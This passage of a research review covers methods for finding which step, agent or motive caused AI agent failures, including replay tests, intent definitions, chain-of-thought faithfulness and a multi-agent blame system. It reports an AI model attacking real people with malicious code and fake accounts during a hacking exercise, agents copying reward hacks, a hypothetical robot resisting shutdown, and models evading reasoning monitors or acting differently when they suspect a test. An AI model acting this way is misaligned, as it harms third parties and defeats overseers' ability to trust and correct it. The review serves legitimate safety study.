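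Shapley values are also difficult to apply to real runs because an investigator may have to keep a later action fixed after changing an earlier one, and the combination may make no sense. For example, the original refund request might refer to an order that the agent did not look up in the changed run.

### Changing an action, a plan or a message

Other methods make a specific correction instead of letting the agent decide again. The table compares three of them with Causal Agent Replay.

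| Method | What it changes | What it runs |
|---|---|---|
| Causal Agent Replay | Usually nothing except the random choice at one step | Many continuations from that step |
| AgenTracer | Replaces actions with correct ones, or inserts faults | Replays to produce training data, but none when diagnosing a new failure |
| DoVer | A plan, or an instruction from the coordinating agent | Three continuations from a saved checkpoint |
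| REFLECT | Adds a repair message to the recorded conversation | The agent from that point, plus control runs |

In *AgenTracer*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues use the replays to train an 8-billion-parameter model to find mistakes by reading transcripts. They report that it beat much larger models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Sonnet, by up to 18% on Who&When. Each diagnosis takes little compute, but it is still an untested prediction.

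DoVer tests its diagnoses of failed runs. It splits each run into separate attempts at the task, has GPT-4o suggest what went wrong in each attempt, and turns the suggestion into a new plan or instruction. After these changes, about 18% of attempts on Who&When tasks succeeded, compared with 28% on an easier set and 49% on maths problems.

Ma and colleagues count a diagnosis as validated if at least two of the three continuations succeed, and as refuted if the agents usually follow the new instruction but make little or no progress. On one group of 99 attempts, they validated 16 diagnoses, partly validated 5 and refuted 21. The other 57 were inconclusive, often because the agents didn't carry out the instruction. In one case, the web-browsing agent had no tool for jumping to the bottom of a page. After the researchers added that tool and improved how the agent read PDFs, DoVer could solve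 three cases that had been inconclusive. The agent had failed in those cases because it lacked a capability, rather than because it made a bad decision at a particular step.

"Refuted" is too strong for some of these results. In the refund example with two mistakes, someone could correctly identify and fix the misread policy at step 5, but the arithmetic error at step 20 would still make the run fail. The failed repair would show only that correcting step 5 was not enough.

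Pakhomov and Nijkamp describe two useful controls in REFLECT, a placebo message and the repair message inserted at the wrong step. If the repair works equally well at the wrong step, its success is no evidence that the suspected step caused the failure. However, REFLECT ran the agent at temperature 0 for the main test and 0.2 for the controls, which could explain part of any difference in results. Pakhomov and Nijkamp add that none of the methods that re-run agents has a reported measurement of replay fidelity.

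### Repairs that leave the cause unknown

A repair can succeed by luck. Luan and colleagues found that restarting from the beginning up to three times fixed 6.9% of 536 failures. A single intervention at a step with visible signs of trouble fixed 20.2%, compared with 3.7% at a random step and 1.3% at the last step. Choosing a suspicious step and giving advice about it helped, but the experiment doesn't show how much each contributed.

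A rerun can succeed without solving the original problem. One task was to find how often it had snowed on New Year's Eve in Chicago over ten years. The agents couldn't extract the data from the web pages. In a later run they still lacked the data but guessed 30% from general weather patterns, and the benchmark accepted the answer.

A detailed repair can also give the agent the solution, in which case success doesn't show that the old plan caused the failure. Canale and Soulis reduce this problem by letting the diagnosing model replace only one action and by removing free-text explanations from that action. On 62 failures, Grok 4.7, the best of 13 models, raised the success rate 51 percentage points above that of the placebo runs, although its lead over the other models was not statistically significant.

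These scores measure repair rather than agreement about the cause. GPT-6 Astra chose the step most popular with the other models in 87% of the failures, more often than any other model, but ranked eighth in successful repairs. Canale and Soulis acknowledge that an effective repair doesn't have to be made at the earliest cause. For example, sending the customer a corrected email may fix the outcome without showing why the first email was wrong.

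### Cost and irreversible actions

Testing every step of a 66-step run, with 20 continuations per step, takes 1,320 continuations. Estimating Shapley values from 100 random orderings, with 20 runs for each combination of steps, would take about 134,000 runs. Another approach is to have a language model read the transcript and choose three suspicious steps to test. With five continuations where the step is changed and five where it is unchanged, testing all three takes 30 runs, but this will miss the cause if the model doesn't choose the right step.

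Each continuation could also issue another refund or send another email. Shah excludes real tools with side effects, and Canale and Soulis use a simulated shop that they can restore exactly. Luan and colleagues use live tools after the chosen step. In one of their cases, Wikipedia answered the original request but rejected the same kind of request during the replay because it had received too many. A private copy of the tools avoids both problems, but the diagnosis then depends on how closely the copy matches the real system.

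It is important to catch mistakes before an agent does something irreversible, but a model that is good at diagnosing failures afterwards may be worse at this. Canale and Soulis had five models watch runs live, without telling them which would fail. Each model could replace one action just before the agent did something irreversible. GPT-6.1 Sol raised the success rate by 45 percentage points when it diagnosed failures afterwards, but by only 31 points when it supervised the same runs. It often intervened early by making the agent read a document, and the agent could still repeat its mistake later. Gemini 3.8 Flash did almost equally well in both roles, with gains of 47 and 46 points.

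## Testing why an agent acted as it did

Finding the step that caused a failure doesn't explain why the agent took it. Suppose an agent deletes a company's customer records. If it believed they were duplicates, the company can fix the problem by giving the agent better information. If it knew they were the only copy and deleted them anyway to free up disk space, better information won't help. The difference can also matter in court, where intent is often a material fact.

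A claim about why an agent acted implies a counterfactual. If the agent deleted the records because it believed they were duplicates, it should be less likely to delete them when it doesn't believe that. An investigator can replay the run from just before the decision, add a note that no other copy exists, and compare the deletion rates with and without the note.

Neither result would be conclusive. If the rate stays the same, the agent may not have believed the note, or it may have had a second reason that was enough by itself, which is another case of overdetermination. If the rate falls, the note may have made the agent more careful in general without changing what it believed about duplicates.

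### Burning down a garage

Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024) use a similar counterfactual to define intention in *The Reasons that Agents Act*. By their definition, an agent intended an outcome of its action if some other action would have been at least as good for the agent, had that action been certain to produce the same outcome.

In their example, Bob burns down a garage to collect the insurance, knowing that the fire will also destroy Alice's car. Suppose Bob values the payment at 100, losing the garage at −40, and regret about the car at −5. The fire is worth 55 to Bob, and doing nothing is worth 0. If Bob would get the payment even without a fire, doing nothing would be worth 100, so Bob would leave the garage alone. Bob therefore intended to get the payment. If something else were going to destroy the car anyway, doing nothing would be worth −5, and Bob would still start the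 fire. Bob therefore foresaw the destruction of the car but didn't intend it.

In symbols, the main condition is

E<sub>π</sub>[U] ≤ E<sub>π̂</sub>[U, with Y as it would have been under π]

where π is the agent's actual policy, π̂ is an alternative, U is how much the agent values the result, and Y is the set of outcomes that stay fixed. No smaller set may satisfy the condition. This rules out the car, because fixing the payment alone is enough to remove Bob's reason for the fire. Y can contain several outcomes because agents often have several reasons. Someone might give to charity to help people, to impress friends and to reduce their taxes, and might still give if only one of those benefits were certain anyway.

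The definition also covers steps towards a goal. A robot that resists being switched off so that it can finish making coffee intends to stay on, because it would stop resisting if nobody could switch it off. The definition captures only what lawyers call direct intent and leaves out indirect intent, which includes side effects that a person knows are almost certain. Someone who blows up a plane for the insurance may not want the passengers to die, but the law can still treat those deaths as intended. An overseer should therefore be careful with a finding that an agent didn't intend some harm, since the agent may have known that the harm would result.

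Ward and colleagues also give a test based on behaviour, since nobody can look up how much a language model values an outcome. The investigator makes the outcome certain and checks whether the agent acts differently. In one demonstration, a user wrote that they might be having a heart attack and asked whether to chew some aspirin. GPT-4 told the user to call the emergency services and not to treat themselves. When the user added that an ambulance was already coming, GPT-4 recommended the aspirin. This suggests GPT-4 gave its first answer to get the user medical help.

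The test gave a stranger result when a user asked GPT-4 to translate French instructions for making C-4, an explosive. GPT-4 translated them, but refused when the user added, "I already know how to make C-4." Taken literally, the test implies that GPT-4 intended to teach the user to make explosives, because it stopped helping when the user claimed to know how already.

Ward and colleagues suggest two explanations. GPT-4 may not have connected the French text with C-4 until the user named it, in which case it never intended to teach anyone about explosives. Or it may have understood the text all along and given more weight to avoiding harm once the user mentioned C-4. Either way, the edit changed more than what the user already knew.

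### Hints that explanations leave out

Reading the agent's own explanation would be much easier than testing why it acted. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer or act, and researchers call this reasoning faithful if it describes what actually influenced the result.

A researcher can test a model's explanation of its answer by asking a multiple-choice question with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor thinks the answer is C. If the hint makes the model switch to C but its reasoning never mentions the professor, the reasoning has left out a cause of the answer. The researcher also has to repeat the question without the hint, because models sometimes change their answers by chance.

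Anthropic's *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) applied this test to Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1, using six kinds of hint. When a hint changed the answer, Claude's reasoning mentioned the hint 25% of the time and R1's did so 39% of the time.

*Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examined 10,506 cases in which a misleading hint influenced one of 12 open-weight reasoning models. The models acknowledged the hint somewhere in 88% of cases, but in 55% of all cases they did so only in the thinking before the answer. Someone who read only the answers would therefore have missed the hint's influence about two-thirds of the time. The 88% doesn't show that models have become more faithful since Anthropic's study, because the two studies used different models and may have counted different things as an acknowledgement.

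A model that leaves an influence out of its explanation isn't necessarily hiding it, since it may not have noticed the influence. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) examined this in solutions that contained an unexplained, illogical shortcut. The researchers had each model grade its own steps in a separate chat. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, without extended thinking, marked a step as clearly illogical in all 13 of its solutions confirmed to contain such a shortcut. The researchers take results like this as a sign that the strongest models are aware of their logical errors. But Claude also marked a step as illogical in 40 of its other 56 solutions, so the 13 cases are fairly weak evidence of awareness. A model that spots an error when grading may also have missed it when writing.

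The cue test can only reveal the influence of cues that a researcher thought to add. A model that always mentions the professor could still leave out something else that affected its answer.

### Predicting behaviour from an explanation

Another test is whether an explanation helps a reader predict what the agent would do in altered cases. Suppose a support agent refuses a refund and explains that the customer missed the 30-day deadline. A reader would predict that the agent would have granted the same request on day 20. If the agent also refuses on day 20, its explanation was false or incomplete.

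Researchers should compare these predictions with those of readers who haven't seen the explanation, since many people would guess anyway that an earlier request has a better chance. They also need to count how often the explanation supports any prediction. An explanation such as "I followed company policy" is hard to prove wrong because readers can predict almost nothing from it.

An explanation can pass this test and still be wrong about the cause. If every late request in the test came from a closed account and every early one from an open account, the deadline would predict the agent's decisions perfectly even if the agent looked only at the account. The altered cases have to include late requests from open accounts and early requests from closed ones.

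### "Personas" on the real internet

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had to question an agent's stated reason for its actions after a real incident. In July 2026, AISI gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise with internet access, in which the model had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took actions outside the exercise that affected real people or organisations in 9 of 43 runs. In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a stranger's software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting the code. Mythos 5 referred to the people it targeted as "personas", as if they were part of the exercise.

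If Mythos 5 attacked because it believed that the maintainer was simulated, it should attack less when told that the maintainer is real. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues tested this at AISI in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026). On long tasks, a model's history becomes too long to keep, so the model continues from a summary. The researchers took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code, replaced wording that wrongly described real people as simulated, and added between 0 and 16 clarifications. They then let the model continue for up to 50 turns, with simulated tools so that it couldn't harm anyone. They tested nine different numbers of clarifications, with 25 runs for each. Separately, they asked the model direct questions about the maintainer.

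The clarifications didn't lower the attack rate. With all 16 in place, Mythos 5 continued the attack in every run. Yet after about four clarifications, it usually said, when asked directly, that the attack was out of scope and would harm a real person. Anyone predicting its behaviour from those answers would have expected it to stop.

The clarifications changed several beliefs at once. They stated that the model was on the live public internet and that the maintainer wasn't an authorised target. They also made the attack look pointless, because the maintainer seemed inactive and the malicious code wouldn't lead to the protected data. If the attack rate had fallen, it would have been impossible to tell which belief was responsible. But the rate stayed the same, and the result is stronger because even all these facts together didn't lower it.

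An explicit order worked much better. When the researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", Mythos 5 continued in only 3 of 25 runs. The summary already stated that the maintainer was real and out of scope, so the order probably caused most of the drop.

Järviniemi and colleagues conclude that Mythos 5 was probably engaged in "motivated reasoning", meaning it reached whatever conclusion would let it continue the task. They identified 15 kinds of invalid argument in models' answers about whether the maintainer was real, and all 15 favoured the view that the maintainer was simulated. In 90% of its answers, Mythos 5 cited a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant in the maintainer's project as evidence of simulation, although many human programmers use such assistants. In 12%, it treated the 2026 date as suspicious, although that was the actual year.

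As the attack went on, Mythos 5 also became more likely to answer that the maintainer was simulated. The researchers had another model, Claude Opus 5, check whether new evidence could explain this. In 18 of 25 runs, it judged that the tool results counted against a link between the maintainer and the exercise, and in one run it judged that they supported a link. The attack may therefore have led to the belief, although one would expect the belief to come first. In a review of separate incidents, Anthropic likewise found that Claude tended to disregard or misinterpret evidence that it was on the real internet.

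The evidence for why Mythos 5 reasoned this way is weaker. Järviniemi and colleagues suspect that training rewarded conclusions that helped the model finish its tasks, but they had little information about how Anthropic trained it. The contradiction between the models' answers and actions also depends partly on what they were asked. Six of the seven models in the main comparison often continued the attack in conditions where they also answered that it would harm real people. When the models were asked simply whether the maintainer was real, the contradiction was clear only for Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5.

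### The same work under another name

Comparing matched conditions can also reveal an influence that an agent never mentions. Suppose a developer gives a model matched coding tasks, framed either as safety research or as capabilities research, which aims to make models more powerful. The model completes 10% of the tasks under the safety framing and 20% under the capabilities framing, but its reasoning never mentions the framing.

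Since the tasks are matched, the framing is the most likely cause of the difference, but it is less clear which aspect of the framing matters. The model might object to some kinds of safety research, such as teaching models to evade monitoring. Calling a task safety research could also make the model suspect a test, or change its idea of a good result. Keeping the safety label and varying only whether the work involves something objectionable could separate these explanations.

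Such a result would also reveal little about any one unfinished task. The model leaves 90% of tasks unfinished under the safety framing and would have left 80% unfinished under the other framing. By the earlier formula, the probability that the safety framing was necessary for a given task to go unfinished is at least (0.90 − 0.80)/0.90, or 11%, and at most 0.20/0.90, or 22%. The framing affects the average rate, but any particular unfinished task would probably have gone unfinished under the other framing too.

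A model's written reasoning may not be enough to establish why it acted as it did. In a safety overview of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI reports that models of this class could evade monitors that read their reasoning, although most of the evidence comes from tests in which the models were told to do so.

### Cheating that teammates got away with

Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied many more agents. Each had to solve a programming problem with one faulty test that correct code would fail. The instructions prohibited writing code just to pass particular tests and told agents to report any task they couldn't complete. Agents could also read a record of their teammates' work.

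In one experiment, 44% of agents using GPT-5.6 Luna cheated when the record showed no teammate cheating, compared with 96% when it showed one accepted cheat. The effect varied between models. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 of its runs, even when the record showed an accepted cheat.

Agents that copied an accepted cheat often wrote that they did so because it had been accepted. Written reasoning can omit the real causes, so Vaid instead kept the cheat the same and changed the information about it in the record. Agents copied the cheat 96% of the time when the record labelled it as accepted. Adding one line stating that an audit had reversed the acceptance lowered this to 68%.

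This is good evidence that the record's account of the cheat affects whether agents copy it. But the added line also stated that the teammate had been penalised, so some agents may have been avoiding a penalty rather than responding to the loss of approval. Approval can't be the whole explanation either, since most agents still copied the cheat after the audit. Vaid suggests that the record also shows agents how to cheat, because it includes code that passes the faulty test. In an experiment with agents working alone, showing them a working cheat without stating its source raised the number that cheated from 4 of 60 to 12 of 60.

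Vaid also looked inside a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B, for signs that it treated cheating as permitted. The scale ran from 0, the level when the model worked alone, to 1, the level after it was told that cheating was allowed. An accepted cheat scored 0.49, and the same cheat without labels scored 0.35. The difference is in the expected direction, but the confidence intervals overlap considerably.

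These experiments show what changes the behaviour of agents in general, but not why a particular agent cheated. By the same formula as before, the audit line would have stopped between 29% and 33% of the agents that copied the accepted cheat, but the data do not identify which ones.

AISI's experiment is more informative about a single act because it started from the summary of one actual run and nearly all the altered runs ended the same way. If Mythos 5 continues the attack in 25 of 25 runs despite the clarifications, those clarifications probably wouldn't have stopped the original run either, provided the simulated continuation was realistic enough.

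### Models that notice a test

An agent that suspects a test may behave differently, which can bias the results in either direction. If it concludes that its surroundings are simulated, it may do things it would avoid when real people could get hurt. It may also behave better than usual because it thinks someone is testing its conduct.

Järviniemi and colleagues encountered both problems when they placed eight models in 100 simulated hacking exercises. The table shows how often three of the models tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise and how often they stated in their reasoning that their tool results were fabricated.

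| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Stated that tool results were fabricated |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Under 10% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | 89% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | 24% |

Astra's tool results really were fabricated, so its 32% may overstate how often it would attack real people. The researchers left Astra out of their main analysis of the original incident for the same reason. Its attacks still broke the rules of the exercise.

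Newer Anthropic models tried to deliver malicious code much less often than Mythos 5. Mythos 5.1 did so in 0.3% of runs and Opus 5.5 in none. But they were also much more likely to suspect that the exercise was a test of alignment, meaning whether a model behaves as its developers intend. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether the improvement came from better training or from awareness of the test.

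To find out whether Opus 5.5 would still have refrained if it hadn't suspected a test, researchers could compare exercises that differ only in how artificial they look. But a more realistic exercise may also make the attack seem easier or more harmful. They also can't simply select the runs in which the model never mentions a test, because it may have suspected one without saying so. Mythos 5 mentioned a possible test in only 2% of runs, but when asked afterwards what the exercise was for, it identified a test of alignment in 45% of its answers. The question itself may have prompted some of those answers.

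A model's reasons for holding back also matter. GPT-5.5 never tried to deliver malicious code, but it mostly cited practical obstacles, such as trouble creating an account, when it stopped short. Opus 5 mostly cited harm or the limits of the exercise. If these explanations are faithful, removing the obstacles should make GPT-5.5 more likely to attack and have much less effect on Opus 5. Järviniemi and colleagues raise this possibility for GPT-5.5 but didn't test it.

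They recommend treating harmful behaviour as important evidence even when a model's reasoning states that everything is simulated. One reason is that Mythos 5 mistook real people for simulated ones in the original incident. They also cite OpenAI's finding that models appeared to believe they were in a simulation in 0.76% of its internal deployment traffic, where the work was real. A model that is dangerous only when it believes nothing is real could therefore still do damage in ordinary use.

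## Dividing responsibility among several agents

Two planning agents each tell a warehouse vehicle to speed up, and it hits a worker. Either command alone would have made the vehicle go too fast to stop in time, so the collision is overdetermined. If an investigator has to name a single culprit, as most benchmarks for failed agent runs require, the choice is arbitrary.

Naming one culprit also fails when an accident requires two mistakes. If one agent sets an unsafe speed and a supervising agent doesn't send the halt order its rules require, both mistakes are but-for causes. *Audita* (Du and Chen, 2026) found signs of this in the Who&When dataset. In 58.7% of its runs, an agent whose role was to check or coordinate the others stayed silent through the decisive error, but the label names a different agent as the culprit. The paper identified the silent agents only by their roles, so some may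 have had no way of noticing the error.

### Half the responsibility each

Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, measure how close each cause came to being decisive. A fact that isn't a cause has a degree of responsibility of 0. For a cause, the degree is

1/(k + 1)

where k is the smallest number of other facts that would have to change before the outcome depended on this one. If a candidate wins an election 6–5, every vote for the winner was decisive, so k is 0 and each of those voters has a degree of 1. If the candidate wins 11–0, five other voters would have to switch before a single vote could decide the result, so each voter's degree is 1/6.

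In the warehouse example, the accident would depend on one speed-up command only if the other had not been given. So k is 1, and each command has a degree of responsibility of 1/2.

Du and Chen adapt the measure to the modified Halpern–Pearl definition. The degree becomes

1/(|X| + |W|)

where |X| is the number of facts in the cause and |W| is the number of other facts that the analyst freezes at their actual values. The two commands form a single cause with two members, and nothing needs freezing, so each again gets 1/2.

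The formula also gives 1/2 for a cause that preempted another potential cause. In the bottle example, Suzy's throw counts as a cause only when "Billy's rock hits" is frozen at false. One cause plus one frozen fact gives 1/2. Billy's throw isn't a cause, so its degree of responsibility is 0.

The original formula can give a different answer here because it counts only facts whose values change. Freezing a fact at its actual value changes nothing, so Suzy's throw has a degree of 1. Chockler and Halpern note that her degree falls to 1/2 if the analyst refuses to imagine that Billy's accurate throw could miss. It is also 1/2 in a simpler model that leaves out whose rock hit the bottle. A degree of responsibility therefore means little unless the analyst also states the formula and the model.

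### Why half the responsibility isn't half the damages

Degrees of responsibility usually don't add up to 1, so they can't generally serve as shares of the damages. They do add up to 1 for the two speed-up commands, but the total is 11/6 in the 11–0 election and 6 in the 6–5 one. When one agent sets an unsafe speed and another fails to send a halt order, each has a degree of 1, but a court can't award the worker 200% of the loss. With Suzy at 1/2 and Billy at 0, half the cost of the bottle would be unpaid.

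Dividing each agent's degree of responsibility by the total would make the shares sum to 1, but the shares could still be unfair. Suppose one agent introduces an error into an instruction and two others pass it on unchanged. All three are but-for causes with a degree of 1, so each would bear a third of the liability, although two of them only relayed the message. Du and Chen describe the degrees as an input to legal judgment, not as a division of liability.

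Degrees of responsibility also don't depend on what anyone knew. Chockler and Halpern therefore define a degree of blame as the degree of responsibility that someone should have expected before acting. In their example, ten marksmen shoot a prisoner, and only one rifle has live bullets, but nobody knows which. The marksman with the live bullets has a degree of responsibility of 1, and the other nine have 0. If each marksman thought all ten rifles equally likely to be loaded, each has a degree of blame of 1/10. A court may care more about what a person *should* have known, as with a doctor who never checked whether a drug was safe for a patient with high blood pressure.

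### From signed messages to a verdict

Du and Chen built Audita for groups of AI agents and robots whose makers, operators and insurers have reasons to blame one another. Every message between agents includes its author, the earlier messages that prompted it and its intended effect, such as a new speed for a vehicle. The author signs the message with a private key, a secret code that nobody else should have. If anyone alters the message later, the signature no longer matches.

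At regular intervals, Audita computes a short code from all the messages in that period and publishes it. The operator, the vehicle's maker and the insurer can each keep a copy. Someone can still delete a message, but the deletion can be detected because the remaining messages will no longer match the published code.

After an accident, someone defines the outcome to investigate, for example that a vehicle came within half a metre of a person. Audita then works in three stages:

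1. It traces the messages that led to the outcome and checks that each command's intended effect happened and contributed. If a safety lock had kept the second speed-up command from reaching the motor, Audita would drop that command here.
2. It grades the remaining commands with the modified Halpern–Pearl definition.
3. It re-runs the incident without each suspected cause, and reports the cause only if the risk of the outcome falls by at least a chosen margin.

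Because the first stage removes preempted commands, the command that actually did the harm gets a degree of 1 instead of 1/2. This is arguably a better account of who caused the accident, since the backup never had any effect. Removing preempted commands also means the formula never needs its frozen facts. Du and Chen prove this for every type of incident they tested, so their experiments don't show how well the formula handles harder cases.

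If messages are missing, Audita reports a range. For example, if someone deletes one of the two speed-up commands, the other command's degree of responsibility is between 1/2 and 1, because it may have been the only one.

### Involved but not culpable

The verdict for each agent has four parts, which Du and Chen take from the law of negligence. Duty covers the rules registered for that agent, and breach covers the ones it broke. Causation is its degree of responsibility, and harm is the outcome and its severity. Audita classes an agent as culpable only if it both broke a rule and has a degree above 0. The planner whose command never reached the motor is therefore not culpable, because it broke a rule but didn't cause the accident. An agent that sent the vehicle along a permitted route and broke no rule isn't culpable either, even if it was a but-for cause.

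This separation matters because a malicious agent can make an innocent one a but-for cause. Suppose the attacker follows the policy "if the route planner sends a message, order a dangerous speed and cite that message; otherwise behave normally". The planner sends an ordinary route and the vehicle hits someone. An accurate replay confirms that the accident would not have happened without the planner's message, and all the signatures are genuine.

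The attacker can even do this without causing the accident. Suppose the attacker would normally have sent a second vehicle down the same corridor, which would have made a collision inevitable. If it holds that vehicle back, the collision depends on the innocent planner's route.

Du and Chen ran both attacks in a total of 600 simulated incidents. The innocent agent's degree of responsibility rose to 1 every time, but Audita never found it culpable. Audita also identified the attacker in every case by replacing the attacker's behaviour with a policy registered in advance and checking whether the innocent agent's involvement disappeared.

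They prove that an agent that followed its rules can never be found culpable in this way, although the result follows almost directly from how they define culpability. An agent that committed a minor breach has much less protection, because the definition requires only that the agent broke some rule and that one of its messages was a cause of the harm, not that the breach caused the harm. If the route planner had also forgotten to file a routine status report, the same attack could make it culpable. Courts avoid this mistake by asking whether the harm came from the risk that made the conduct wrongful, as with the speeding car and the falling tree.

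Honest mistakes create the opposite problem. An agent can follow every rule and still produce a wrong answer that causes harm, so an auditor who has only the record can't both clear every agent that followed the rules and catch every harmful wrong answer.

### Maths problems and simulated accidents

Du and Chen first tested Audita on teams of language models solving school maths problems. A planner divided up the work, three solvers answered, an aggregator combined their answers by a stated rule, and a verifier checked the result. The researchers inserted faults and collected 145 failures in three separate sets. In 138 of them (95%), a solver and the aggregator shared responsibility. They report a range of 95–98% across the three sets, but their counts for one set, 43 of 47, come to 91%.

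They also built CulpaBench, a benchmark of more than 1,000 simulated incidents in a facility with several robots. The table shows each method's error, which is the distance between the degrees it reported and the correct ones. The first column of figures is for the maths teams and the others are for CulpaBench.

| Method | Maths teams | Two sufficient commands | One command locked out | Preemption | Omission | Relayed error |
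|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audita | 0.170 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Audita without duties | 0.408 | 0.667 | 0.667 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Language model reading the whole record | 0.589 | 0.5 | 0.017 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Changing one step at a time | 0.408 | 1 | 0.667 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Shapley values | 0.223 | 0.833 | 0.667 | 0.095 | 0.667 | 0 |

On the maths problems, Audita could look up the correct answers when deciding whether an agent had broken a rule. A version without access to these answers did slightly better, at 0.159, so the method doesn't depend on information that nobody would have in practice.

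Most of Audita's advantage comes from the duties. Without them, its error on the maths problems was the same as for changing one step at a time. But the correct degrees of responsibility also took the duties into account, which methods such as Shapley values cannot do. Audita's advantage is therefore partly due to using the same definition of responsibility as the correct answers. Shapley values were more accurate than Audita when the team used the smallest model, with an error of 0.041 against 0.111. Qwen2.5-72B, an older open language model, read the records, and a current model might do much better.

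Du and Chen calculated the correct degrees for CulpaBench by re-running the simulation and applying the same definition that Audita uses, with separately written code. The perfect scores are therefore good evidence that Audita applies the definition correctly, but not that a court would agree with the definition.

Audita also had better evidence. The incidents with two sufficient commands and those with one command locked out have identical transcripts. Only data about the robots' movements distinguish them, so no method that uses only the transcript could get both right.

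CulpaBench draws on 42 public records of robot accidents, but none involved overdetermination, and only one involved an instruction passed along a chain. Du and Chen included overdetermination because it matters in legal theory. Omissions were much more common in the records, so the results on them are probably more useful in practice. In 74 incidents, a vehicle hit a worker during maintenance because nobody had sent the required halt order. Audita blamed only the agent that should have sent it. Language models blamed an innocent agent in 67–100% of runs unless the researchers listed the silent agent as a possible answer. In 300 other incidents, nobody was at fault. The language models always blamed someone, even though "NONE" was an option.

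Audita had no clear advantage on Who&When, where it had only transcripts and couldn't re-run anything. A reduced version named the right agent in 41% of cases, compared with 41–51% for language models using the same transcripts.

### Replays, unrecorded messages and stolen keys

Audita's guarantees assume that investigators can re-run the system exactly, that agents influence one another only through recorded messages, and that nobody steals a key.

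Exact replay requires a fixed model, saved random seeds and a server that runs one replay at a time. With a model hosted by an outside provider, Audita can do only a distributional replay, so it repeats the run many times and reports a cause only if

measured fall in risk ≥ δ + 2√(ln(4/α)/(2n))

where δ is the chosen margin, α is the accepted chance of a false report and n is the number of replays with and without the suspected cause. For α = 5% and 100 replays of each kind, the measured risk has to fall by about 30 percentage points more than the margin. A command that raised the risk of a collision from 70% to 90% would usually go unreported. With 1,000 replays of each kind, the extra requirement falls to about 9 points.

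Some parts of a real incident can't be replayed. Audita treats human supervisors as participants, but nobody can restore a person's state of mind and run it again. The physical accident also has to be simulated, and Du and Chen haven't yet tested Audita on real robots.

Influence is harder to detect when it isn't recorded, such as when a manager phones an operator or one agent changes a file that another reads. When Du and Chen moved 31% of the coordination to unrecorded channels, Audita missed 15.7% of the responsibility but didn't assign too much to anyone in 1,200 simulated cases.

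Even recorded messages can mislead, because each agent decides which earlier messages to cite. Language models often leave real influences out of their explanations, and they could leave them out of their citations too. If an agent acts on a message without citing it, Audita may drop that message in the first stage and never test it by replay.

Signatures are very effective against forgery as long as the keys are safe. In 450 tests, forged messages had no effect on Audita's verdict, but when the researchers removed the signatures, the same forgeries made Audita blame an innocent agent every time. Someone with a stolen key could send a dangerous command that looks exactly like the victim's own, and Audita would find the victim culpable. Du and Chen report no experiment with stolen keys. Even when a signature is genuine, a court would still have to decide whether the agent's developer or the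 company using it is liable.

### Who writes the duties?

When Du and Chen kept the causal facts the same and changed only the registered duties, the finding of culpability changed in 69.8% of cases. Whoever writes the duties therefore has much control over the verdict. A warehouse operator could register a duty for the vehicle's software to detect every unsafe command, which would make the software supplier culpable in almost any accident. The maths teams are a milder example, where the aggregator shared responsibility so often only because it had a duty that, if met, would have prevented the failures.

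Agreeing on the duties before an accident would help, especially if the supplier and the insurer also had to sign the agreement. But a court might still find one of the duties unreasonable, or decide that an agent should have taken a precaution nobody had written down.

The result also depends on the causal model, including the outcome chosen, since "came within half a metre" can give a different answer from "injured a worker". Audita usually tests a command by removing it, whereas a court compares wrongful conduct with lawful conduct. If one command both sends a vehicle across the warehouse and sets an excessive speed, removing it leaves the vehicle parked and prevents the accident. A court would ask whether the vehicle would still have hit the worker at a permitted speed.

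### What the EU's required logs would show

The EU AI Act's duty to keep records for high-risk systems doesn't apply yet, although Du and Chen write that the Act already imposes it. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the duty from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as certain biometric systems, and to 2 August 2028 for those that are high-risk because they are part of a regulated product. Systems already on the market by the relevant date are generally exempt unless their design changes significantly.

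Robots will come under separate rules. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) explains that the technical requirements for AI with a safety function in machines will move into the EU's machinery law. The European Commission has to add matching requirements to that law that apply by 2 August 2028. An agent that manages an online shop's customer records probably wouldn't count as high-risk, so the duty wouldn't cover it.

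*Article 12*, as given on the European Commission's page, requires that high-risk systems be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime, including events that help to identify risks and monitor the system's operation. Only remote biometric identification systems have a specific list of what to record, such as the times of each use and the people who checked the results. The article doesn't mention signatures, protection against tampering, links between messages or the saved data needed for a replay.

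Even a basic log could be valuable in court. It might show that the vehicle received an order to speed up at 10:02 and hit the worker at 10:03, with no halt order in between. If the log isn't signed, the parties may need other evidence that nobody edited it, but courts already handle such disputes about ordinary business records.

The log might not show who was responsible for stopping the vehicle. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that typical logs of inputs, outputs and tool calls leave out how people and AI systems delegate tasks and oversee one another. It proposes also recording each transfer of authority, each check by an overseer and who made the final decision. Those additions would help a court identify duties and breaches, but it would still take a causal model or a replay to establish whether the worker would have escaped injury without the order.

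The evidence may also be gone by the time of a lawsuit. Companies that supply or use high-risk systems must keep the logs they control for a period that suits the system's purpose, but the minimum is only six months (the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19* page; the European Commission's *Article 26* page).
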